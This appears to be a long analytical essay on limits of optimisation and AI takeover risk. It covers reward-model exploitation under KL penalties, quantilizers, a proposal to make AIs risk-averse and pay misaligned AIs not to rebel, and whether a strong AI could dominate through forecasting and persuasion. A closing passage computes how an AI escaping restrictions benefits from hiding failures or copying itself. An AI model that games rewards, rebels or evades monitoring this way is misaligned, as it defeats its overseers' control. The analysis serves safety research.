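Optimising the score U = V + X works well if the error X is normal and independent of the true value V. The best policy multiplies the default probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, V ends up with the same distribution as if the optimiser had maximised it directly with the same β. If V and X are both standard normal, the expected true value is 1/β and the divergence from the default is 1/β² nats. Half of that divergence comes from raising the error, but the expected true value still grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

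Kwa and colleagues state this result slightly too broadly, for all light-tailed errors. It requires a tail lighter than every exponential. With an exponential error of mean 1, a best policy exists only if β is above 1, and the expected true value stays below 1. For smaller β, a policy can increase the objective without limit by raising the error alone.

With heavy-tailed errors, the KL penalty can fail even when it is very severe. In its main theorem, *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean as high as desired and a KL divergence from the original as small as desired. The proof raises the total probability of outcomes above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant.

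Suppose P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1, and take c = 5.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it by default | Chance after the change | Increase in average score | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 9.9 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.5% | 10.0 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.0005% | 10.0 | 0.0001 |

The average score rises by about 10 in every row, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Choosing a larger c raises the score further. The policy behaves almost exactly like the default, except that it very rarely produces an outcome with an enormous error. If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the default can't improve it by much. For a standard normal V, a divergence of 0.0001 bits allows an improvement of at most about 0.01.

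The theorem does not require value and error to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues extend it to language models, where each added word leads to a definite next state and the reward depends only on the finished text. However, it proves only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, in which case true value might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. Once the average score is large, making rare errors more extreme raises the average without increasing the divergence, while good ordinary answers increase the divergence for a modest gain.

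#### Whether reward models have heavy tails

To test whether this happens in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random text and to text from the language model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, but the distribution of scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 30,000 random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that produced their best find 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, which is very little for more than 13 nats of KL divergence.

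This is reasonable evidence against extremely heavy tails in those two models. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because the search covered a tiny share of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a more capable optimiser might find high scores that this search missed.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good outcome either, because real errors are unlikely to be independent of true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising hard against small reward models eventually lowers true performance. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score also make answers worse.

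They give a simple example of how dependence can defeat selection. True value is standard normal. The error has a variance of 4 if the true value lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise there is no error. The scores are right on average at every true value, and all the tails are light. But the highest scores nearly all come from mediocre options with large errors, so the true value can't rise above 1 however demanding the selection. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre options.)

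### Quantilizers

KL divergence is a weak restraint on rare outcomes because it averages over everything the optimiser does. In the last row of the table above, the chance of an extreme outcome rises by a factor of five million with a divergence of 0.0001 bits. A stricter rule would limit how much more likely *any* outcome can become.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an optimiser of this kind, the *quantilizer*, in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The motivating example is a system told to make money on the stock market, with an objective that doesn't penalise causing a crash. A quantilizer starts with a default distribution of actions, such as those a human trader might take, ranks them by proxy score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, such as the best-scoring 1%.

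This gives a limit on harm even when we don't know what the harm is. Let D(a) be the default probability of action a, and let c(a) be its harm, which is never negative.

1. The quantilizer takes each action with a probability of at most D(a)/q.
2. Its expected harm is therefore at most Σ c(a) D(a)/q.
3. This is 1/q times the expected harm of the default.

If human traders cause a crash once in a million trades, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 trades. No other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. To guarantee the limit for every possible kind of harm, a method can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as human traders do. Within that limit, the expected score is highest when the highest-scoring actions get the full increase, as they do in a quantilizer.

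Choosing the best of n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, since each draw has only the default chance of being a given action. In the glitch example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% has an expected true value of 2.16, compared with 2.07 for the best of 1,000. The quantilizer's expected true value falls to 1.87 at q = 1%, and to zero at q = 0.01% because the glitched options then fill the entire top fraction.

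The guarantee is only as good as the default, so it means little for tasks that no human has done safely. It also weakens with each decision. If a quantilizer makes 20 choices in a row, each from the top 10%, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it was by default. Applying the method once to whole plans avoids this, but requires a reliable default distribution over those plans. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one of the people who proposed the risk-averse AIs described below said that how to train a quantilizer in practice is an open problem.

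### Goals that can be completed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that giving an optimiser a goal it can finish isn't enough to restrain it. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. After making ten, it still can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that all ten meet the specification. More resources could always reduce the remaining doubt a little, so it keeps acquiring them.

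In this argument, uncertainty makes the agent do more, because an agent certain of success would have no reason to continue. To test this, suppose success is worth 1, the chance of failure starts at 1, and each check halves that chance.

1. The kth check reduces the chance of failure by 1/2^k.
2. If a check costs 0.001, it is worth making as long as 1/2^k is above 0.001.
3. The ninth check gains 1/512, or about 0.002, which is more than it costs. The tenth would gain 1/1,024, which is slightly less.

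The agent therefore stops after nine checks and accepts a 0.2% chance of failure. If the penalty for each check is a million times smaller, it stops after 29, only 20 more, and if there is no penalty, it never stops.

Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if the agent loses nothing by becoming more certain, or if its losses shrink at least as fast as its gains. When each check removes a fixed share of the doubt, a small loss per check is enough to stop the agent. However, the loss has to count in the agent's own objective. An agent that cares only about its ten paperclips loses nothing by using up other people's electricity.

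The kind of uncertainty also matters, because repeated checks can't remove an error they all share. If every check relies on one camera that is wrong 1% of the time, the agent has a reason to build a second camera, or to take over a factory that makes them, if the effort lowers its score by less than 0.01.

An agent could instead stop once success is likely enough. If it needs 99% confidence, it stops after seven checks, even if more checks would use no resources. But this rule doesn't determine how the agent reaches 99%, so a drastic plan may qualify just as well as a modest one. An agent that picks at random among acceptable plans has the same problems as the threshold rule in the theorems about tails.

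A commenter on Forethought's newsletter suggested that AIs need diminishing marginal utility so that they don't use up the world's resources making sure they have finished a task. Diminishing utility for the *product* wouldn't prevent this, because the paperclip agent already gets no extra utility from an eleventh paperclip and still keeps checking.

### Agents that dislike gambles

Diminishing marginal utility can also restrain an agent by making it unwilling to gamble what it already has or expects to get. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AI systems to have this attitude towards resources such as money and computing power. The proposal is meant as a second line of defence in case an AI turns out to be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

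The recommended utility function for wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

This is called *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. Forethought uses α = 0.01 per dollar as an example. Such an agent prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, because u(40) is 0.33 and half of u(100) is 0.32. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the agent values the gamble the same as a certain $38.

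#### Paying an AI not to rebel

Suppose an AI believes that if it tried to seize control of the world, it would have a 50% chance of succeeding and would get nothing if it failed. Its developers offer to pay it x dollars if it cooperates, and it believes there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word.

1. Utility never exceeds 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5, even if success would bring unlimited resources.
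2. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. This is greater than 0.5 if e^(−0.01x) is less than 1/51, which requires x to be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393.

A payment of $394 is therefore enough. A *risk-neutral* AI, whose utility is proportional to its resources, would have to be paid at least 98% of what it could win by rebelling. The 50% chance of failure halves the value of rebellion for both agents. This still leaves the risk-neutral AI with an enormous expected gain from rebelling, but the risk-averse AI can get more than half of its maximum utility from a few hundred dollars.

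The payment needed depends on how much more likely the AI thinks it is to be paid than to rebel successfully. In the figures below, the chance of successful rebellion is fixed at 50%.

| Chance that the developers pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $81 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% or less | No payment is enough |

The exact degree of risk aversion matters less than one might expect. With an α 10,000 times smaller, the payment at 51% is about $3.9 million, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for a very productive AI. But too much risk aversion is a problem. An AI with α = 1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, whereas an AI with α = 0.01 would cooperate.

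#### Which risks restrain a CARA agent

Only some kinds of uncertainty restrain a CARA agent. Suppose its wealth also depends on a random amount Z that has nothing to do with its choice, such as the state of the economy. For any option X,

E[e^(−α(X + Z))] = E[e^(−αX)] × E[e^(−αZ)].

The last factor is the same for every option, so it can't change which is best. A more random environment makes this agent more cautious only if it adds risk to some options and not to others. Forethought counts this as an advantage for training, because developers can tell which choice is correct without knowing the AI's existing wealth or future income.

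Repeating a gamble also doesn't make it more attractive to an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Most people who would refuse one 50% chance of $100 and take a certain $40 instead would accept 100 such gambles over a certain $4,000, because averaging removes most of the risk. The total averages $5,000 and is at least $4,000 about 98% of the time. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 values the set at only about $3,800, so it still prefers the certain $4,000. Forethought argues that this makes CARA stable, since an AI couldn't reason its way back to risk neutrality by noticing that it faces many gambles or has many copies. The preference looks unwise to a human, but it satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit the AI with the usual sequences of losing trades.

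#### Objections to the proposal

A serious practical objection is that developers can train an AI only on small gambles, while its safety depends on how it would treat a real chance of seizing power. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) partly tested this by training the language model Qwen3-8B on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to $100, then giving it choices with astronomical prizes. The model chose the cooperative option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after the most successful methods, which still left it choosing the gamble in nearly a third of cases.

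Dhoot and colleagues tried to give models a general character instead of training them on examples of the test. They wrote a description of a risk-averse agent and trained models to behave as if that description were always in front of them. On tests that changed the format of the question, the best versions of two Qwen models chose the right option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. The results were less consistent for two of Google's Gemma models, and the larger one became too cautious when it answered without calculating. All four models also showed a stronger preference for short-term rewards. These experiments support the idea that risk aversion can carry over to unfamiliar questions, but they are much weaker evidence about how an AI would act when it expects its choice to have real consequences.

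Another objection is that a risk-averse AI might be too afraid of disasters to be useful. CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one. For an agent with α = 0.01 and zero starting wealth, the largest possible gain in utility is 1, while losing $1,000 reduces utility by about 22,000. The agent would therefore refuse a bet with a 99.99% chance of any prize, however large, and a 0.01% chance of losing $1,000. If the AI were this risk-averse about human welfare, it might disobey an instruction that slightly increased the risk of a terrible outcome, or take drastic action to prevent one. Forethought replies that payment gives the AI a way to soften a catastrophe, which the AI often values almost as much as preventing it. Forethought accepts that this reply fails for some instructions, and recommends against combining CARA with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

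Risk aversion might also remove a useful warning. Several readers pointed out that an AI that never gambles would rebel only when it was nearly certain to win, so people would see no failed attempts beforehand. The reply was that developers could pay a misaligned AI to reveal itself, which would provide similar evidence without the damage. Critics doubt that a confession would alarm governments as much as a real attempt. They are probably right, but waiting for failed attempts means accepting some chance that one succeeds.

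The proposal also stops working if an AI is confident enough that a rebellion would succeed. An AI that sees a 99% chance of being paid will still rebel if it sees a 99.5% chance of winning, however risk-averse it is. Forethought acknowledges this limit and hopes developers can pay earlier, less powerful AIs to help make the later ones safe.

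## Whether a strong optimiser will dominate its surroundings

A risk-averse AI has no reason to hold back from a conflict that it is nearly certain to win, so it matters how often a stronger optimiser does win. Many arguments about superintelligent AI assume that a system much better than people at choosing actions would come to control whatever happens around it. This claim needs three premises:

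1. The optimiser has a large advantage over its rivals in choosing actions.
2. It has enough information, and enough means to act, such as money, machines or people who follow its instructions.
3. The outcome is sensitive to that advantage, so that choosing better actions changes who wins.

Noise can weaken all three, but the claim doesn't require the optimiser to predict or control everything, because its rivals face the same noise. Suppose that storms ruin a third of all fishing trips. A company that is better at finding fish still catches more than its competitors and may eventually buy them out, although it can't forecast a single storm. (The Game of Life control question is harder than this, since the designer there must control a whole grid from one small corner.)

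### How luck shrinks an advantage

A player who wins 55% of games has only a 55% chance of winning a contest decided by a single game. In a match of 101 games, the same player needs 51 wins and averages 55.6, with a standard deviation of 5, and so wins the match about 84% of the time.

| Chance of winning one game | Best of 11 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
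| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

The table assumes that luck in one game is independent of luck in the next.

Real rivals often compete until one of them has nothing left. Suppose two players bet one chip on each game, and the stronger wins 55% of the time. Let r be the odds against the stronger player, 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82. If the stronger player starts with a chips and the weaker with b, the stronger ends up with all of them with probability

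(1 − r^a)/(1 − r^(a+b)).

| Stronger player's chips | Weaker player's chips | Chance that the stronger takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 87% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 18% |

A modest edge in each game is enough to beat a rival a hundred times richer, provided that the stronger player can survive some early bad luck and the rival keeps playing. The weaker player can refuse to play, or improve its chances by playing fewer games for higher stakes. For example, if each player starts with ten chips and the weaker one wins 45% of games, it wins all the chips 12% of the time when they bet one chip per game, but 45% of the time when they stake all ten on a single game.

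### Skill and chance in real games

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, estimated how much skill matters in games that people actually play. They gave every player an Elo rating, the system that chess federations use. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula predicts an average score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. In a game of pure chance, past results predict nothing and everyone ends up with nearly the same rating. The spread of ratings therefore shows how far skill separates the players.

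For comparison, "50%-chess" is a set of 4.25 million real chess results with half of them replaced by random ones. The last column of the table shows how many matches a player one standard deviation better than the opponent must play to have a 75% chance of winning more than half of them.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Average score of a player one standard deviation better | Matches needed |
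|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| 50%-chess | 45 | 56% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Poker (two players) | 23 | 53% | 105 |
| Crazy Eights (three players) | 2 | 50.3% | 12,637 |

Poker ratings are about as close together as chess ratings would be if three-quarters of chess results were random. Yet some people make a living from poker. Duersch and colleagues explain that professionals play many matches, often several at once, and look for weak opponents. In two-player poker, opponents' ratings differ by 1.3 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.7 in chess. A strong optimiser could use both methods wherever it can choose its contests.

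These measurements don't show how well a much stronger newcomer could do. A narrow spread can mean that luck decides most games, or that the existing players are about equally good. If everyone played noughts and crosses perfectly, the spread would be zero even though the game involves no luck. The Elo formula is also unreliable for very unequal players in games with a lot of chance. In 50%-chess, half of the results are random, so nobody can average more than 75%, but the formula predicts 79% for a player at the 99th percentile against one at the 1st.

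### Random play as protection

A weaker player can sometimes use noise as a defence. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each hand with probability ⅓ is equally likely to win, lose or draw, whatever the opponent chooses. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the expected result is zero however capable the opponent is, because the play has no pattern to exploit. The random player can't exploit the opponent either, but gives up little by this when the opponent is much stronger.

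This protection disappears if the opponent sees the hand in time to respond. Suppose the opponent identifies the hand correctly with probability q before choosing, and when wrong is equally likely to mistake it for either of the other two. It then plays whatever beats the hand it thinks it saw.

1. With probability q it is right, and wins.
2. With probability (1 − q)/2 it makes the mistake that leads to a draw.
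3. With probability (1 − q)/2 it makes the mistake that leads to a loss.

Its average gain is q − (1 − q)/2 = (3q − 1)/2. This is zero if it is only guessing (q = ⅓), 0.25 a round if it is right half the time, and 1 if it is always right. In 2012, a laboratory at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that wins every round against people. A high-speed camera recognises the shape of the human hand as it forms, and the robot responds within a few hundredths of a second, so it doesn't need to understand its opponent.

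Random play also can't make a bad position good. If a guard can watch only one of ten doors and a burglar will try one of them, choosing at random gives the guard only a 10% chance of catching the burglar, however clever the burglar is. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a best average result they can guarantee if they may randomise, but that result can still be bad for one of them.

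In complicated games, finding the right random mixture of moves takes a lot of optimisation. In 2015, computer scientists at the University of Alberta announced a nearly unbeatable strategy for a simple form of two-player poker. Computing it took about 900 years of processor time. Outside games, a rival can change the rules or add new moves, and a mixture that was safe may then be easy to beat.

### Whether chaos rules out a large advantage

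In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question whether a superintelligence would have "ample headroom" above humans in every field. They imagine a system whose intelligence, memory and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. Generalising Heninger's pinball calculation, they argue that even this system would need predictions to plan, and that chaos severely limits what it can predict, however intelligent it is.

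Heninger and Johnson suggest that human behaviour may be partly chaotic too, since single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can be. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, because it couldn't always predict how they would react. They treat this as an open question. They also accept that many tasks still leave much room for better performance, and that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't.

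Critics reply that any argument from chaos to the weakness of superintelligence would apply equally well to humanity, yet people have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon. They did so by finding regularities in the world and building on them. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence couldn't do far better. Showing this would require an argument that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities, and the argument would still have to allow for the progress people expect to make by themselves.

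The reply refutes the view that chaos by itself prevents domination. It is less damaging to Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some tasks have a low limit on performance. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that the two sides misunderstand each other, because a system can far surpass humans without being omniscient. His example is an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually able people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. It would be a formidable rival even though it still couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead.

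The critics haven't shown that much usable regularity remains, either. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) offers some evidence that it does in at least one field. The essay notes that accuracy in predicting protein shapes had stalled at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The 40% was mostly achieved by other computer programs rather than by unaided people. It still shows how a limit of current methods can look like a limit of nature, though one such case tells us little about elections or wars.

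#### Avoiding chaos and exploiting it

A capable planner can often get what it wants from a chaotic system without predicting it, as engineers do when they confine fusion plasma. It can choose plans that work whatever the system does. For example, people can build a roof instead of forecasting rain. It can also change the system. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot fast enough can hold it upright, even if nobody measures where the pendulum is.

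Manipulating people doesn't always require detailed predictions. A swindler who writes to a million people and fools one in a thousand has a thousand victims, without needing to predict which ones. If human behaviour is partly chaotic, it is harder to steer a particular person for a long time, but the chaos does little to protect a population.

Weaker agents can also use unpredictability to their advantage. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter argued that a single nudge from a distant superintelligence would achieve little against agents who can observe its effects and correct them quickly. If those agents also base some decisions on randomness that the superintelligence can't influence, it can't calculate in advance where its nudge will lead. The commenter made exceptions for interventions that disable the other agents or leave something behind to keep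 steering. A strong optimiser would be most likely to choose those interventions, so the protection is limited.

### Whether people are already near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim about low ceilings on performance in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect that many fields, such as forecasting and persuasion, have a high "irreducible error" from randomness in the world, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

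Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. By humans they mainly mean teams, especially teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience or badly calibrated probabilities. People often repeat these predictions as if they covered all forecasting and all persuasion.

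#### What a forecasting score can reveal

The usual measure of forecasting is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event has probability p given all the information a forecaster could obtain, and the forecast is f, the expected score is

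p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's own. We can observe only their sum, so the claim about human limits is hard to check. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) scored 0.081 in October 2025 on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the best language model scored 0.101. If the irreducible error averaged 0.07, the superforecasters' own error was only 0.011, and nobody could do much better. If it averaged 0.02, their own error was 0.061, and a better forecaster could improve on their score substantially.

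Sport probably has a high floor. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that prediction markets on sport beat constant answers of 50% by only 0.04, scoring 0.21. A perfect forecaster would also score 0.21 if every favourite had a 70% chance of winning. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, professional forecasters beat the simple baseline by 0.13. The post concludes that further gains of an ordinary size are possible, but that nobody should expect miracles from better forecasters. This seems right, though we can't tell from the comparison where the floor is for either kind of question.

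#### AI against human forecasters

AI forecasts improved quickly during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professional forecasters above every AI system and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In March, superforecasters still led ForecastBench, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services. It added that few of the questions had been settled and that most of those were short-range. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that by July, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between the best AI systems and skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench.

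On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants forecast events such as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and scored points for forecasts that were close to the truth early and stayed close. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place, and humans third and fourth. In earlier contests, a bot run by Metaculus came 37th of 551 in the summer of 2025, and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring of 2026.

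The cup is weak evidence of a lead. Its human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the winner of any large tournament is likely to have had some luck. Telling the Future, whose author has worked with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. One developer in Texas built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This could be because forecasts are already nearly as accurate as they can be, so extra effort adds little, but it could also be luck in a single tournament.

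One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. At fair odds, a trader with no skill has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if the trader had been picked at random, but this trader became known because of the profit. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, millions of Americans use Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket. Among a million unskilled traders who took the biggest possible risks, about 18 could have done as well. The start-up FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 between June and September. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a founder claims to have beaten the stock market by 25%, but independent records over a longer period are needed to support such claims.

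#### Which forecasts matter for domination

An optimiser needs to predict the effects of its possible actions, but forecasting tournaments mostly test unconditional predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there thought AI had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

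Even a good conditional forecast may not describe the effect of an action. If a bad economy helps the opposition win, an opposition victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can distinguish prediction from causation, because researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Nobody has properly tested AI on forecasts several years ahead, where a forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks human judgement still has an advantage.

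The evidence to October 2026 shows AI level with very good human forecasters on short-range questions, and perhaps slightly ahead. It doesn't show a ceiling at the human level. One sign of a ceiling would be that scores stop improving as AI systems get more data and computing power, but AI reached parity too recently for anyone to know whether this has happened. Some remaining errors look avoidable. AI forecasters can't read certain web pages, and they sometimes apply probability incorrectly. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI year after year. Because these errors all go in the same direction, they may be a single large mistake, but they don't look like irreducible noise.

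Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore not clearly failed, though it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025. *AI and Its Consequences*, by critics of the prediction, gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans on geopolitical questions by the end of November 2026. The critics' test excludes humans who use AI, while the original prediction allows simple automated tools, so the two sides could disagree even about a clear result. Extrapolating from the recent trend is also risky, and AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that enthusiasts do it too readily.

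Speed and low cost may be more important advantages than accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An optimiser no more accurate than a good human team could still use forecasts for thousands of decisions where its rivals have to guess.

#### AI against human persuaders

Persuasion experiments show a larger gap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or an AI, without being told which. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

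The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in every group except the random crowd workers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. Most of them later returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their own conversations.

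| Persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the experiments with crowd workers and debaters, AI shifted agreement by an average of 13.9 points, while the best individual human shifted it by an estimated 9.9. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. If irreducible randomness in how people respond limits persuasion, the best human persuaders in these experiments were well below that limit.

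The AI's lead seems to come from speed. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

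This partly fits the view in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can far surpass people where speed matters, as in chess, but they think speed is irrelevant in most areas. Speed does matter when arguing by text. The tie at human speed might suggest that people are already about as persuasive per word as anyone could be, although the restricted AI used only one prompted strategy, and a different one might have done better. The experiments also blocked copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so people with prepared text or AI assistance might have narrowed the gap.

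#### Persuasion against self-interest

These results don't settle the prediction about self-interest, since people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy in a survey. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

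Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a similar test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. A £1 donation is an even weaker test. The result shows that AI has a clear lead at influencing small donations, but not that it can get people to harm themselves or betray an employer.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events are already falsifying this prediction too, citing suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots and a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II, possibly with a chatbot's encouragement. These cases suggest that chatbots can contribute to people acting against their own interests. But the prediction compares AI with trained humans. Individual cases don't provide that comparison, and human manipulators have led people to similar acts.

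The effects also faded. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on the participants who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI still led by 1.5 points. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and it doesn't show what repeated conversations would do.

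Whether a narrow lead matters depends on the contest. Suppose a campaign uses an AI to talk to one voter in ten and permanently wins 2% of those voters from the other side. Its margin rises by 0.4 percentage points, which is enough to decide only a very close election. If the other side uses an equally good AI, the two effects roughly cancel.

### Turning an advantage into power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they dispute that capable systems must therefore gain *power*, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people can withhold power by limiting a system's access to tools and data, monitoring what it does and stopping it automatically when it crosses a threshold. Critics answer that intelligence has usually brought power. The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and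 an AI could hire people and other AIs.

Noise affects both sides of this contest. Suppose that a system tries to escape its restrictions and each attempt succeeds 1% of the time.

- If failures have no consequences, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.
- If people notice half of its failures and shut it down when they do, its chance of ever succeeding is about 2%, however many attempts it plans.
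- If they notice only one failure in a hundred, its chance rises to about 50%.

The chance of success per attempt is the same in all three cases. Whether an optimiser can dominate by taking many small chances therefore depends heavily on whether it can keep trying after a failure, as a poker professional can after losing a hand. A system that can hide its failures, or copy itself to places where nobody can switch it off, is in a much stronger position than one that can't.

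In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that AI's effect on society depends more on how people deploy and adopt it than on its capability. This is a reasonable defence of their view about power, but not of a prediction about accuracy or persuasiveness, which researchers can test whether or not anyone adopts the systems.

Control over access can also shift power to a third party. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a political contest rely on the same few AI systems, the companies that supply them could tilt the result by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. The rivals would then be evenly matched, but both would depend on the suppliers.
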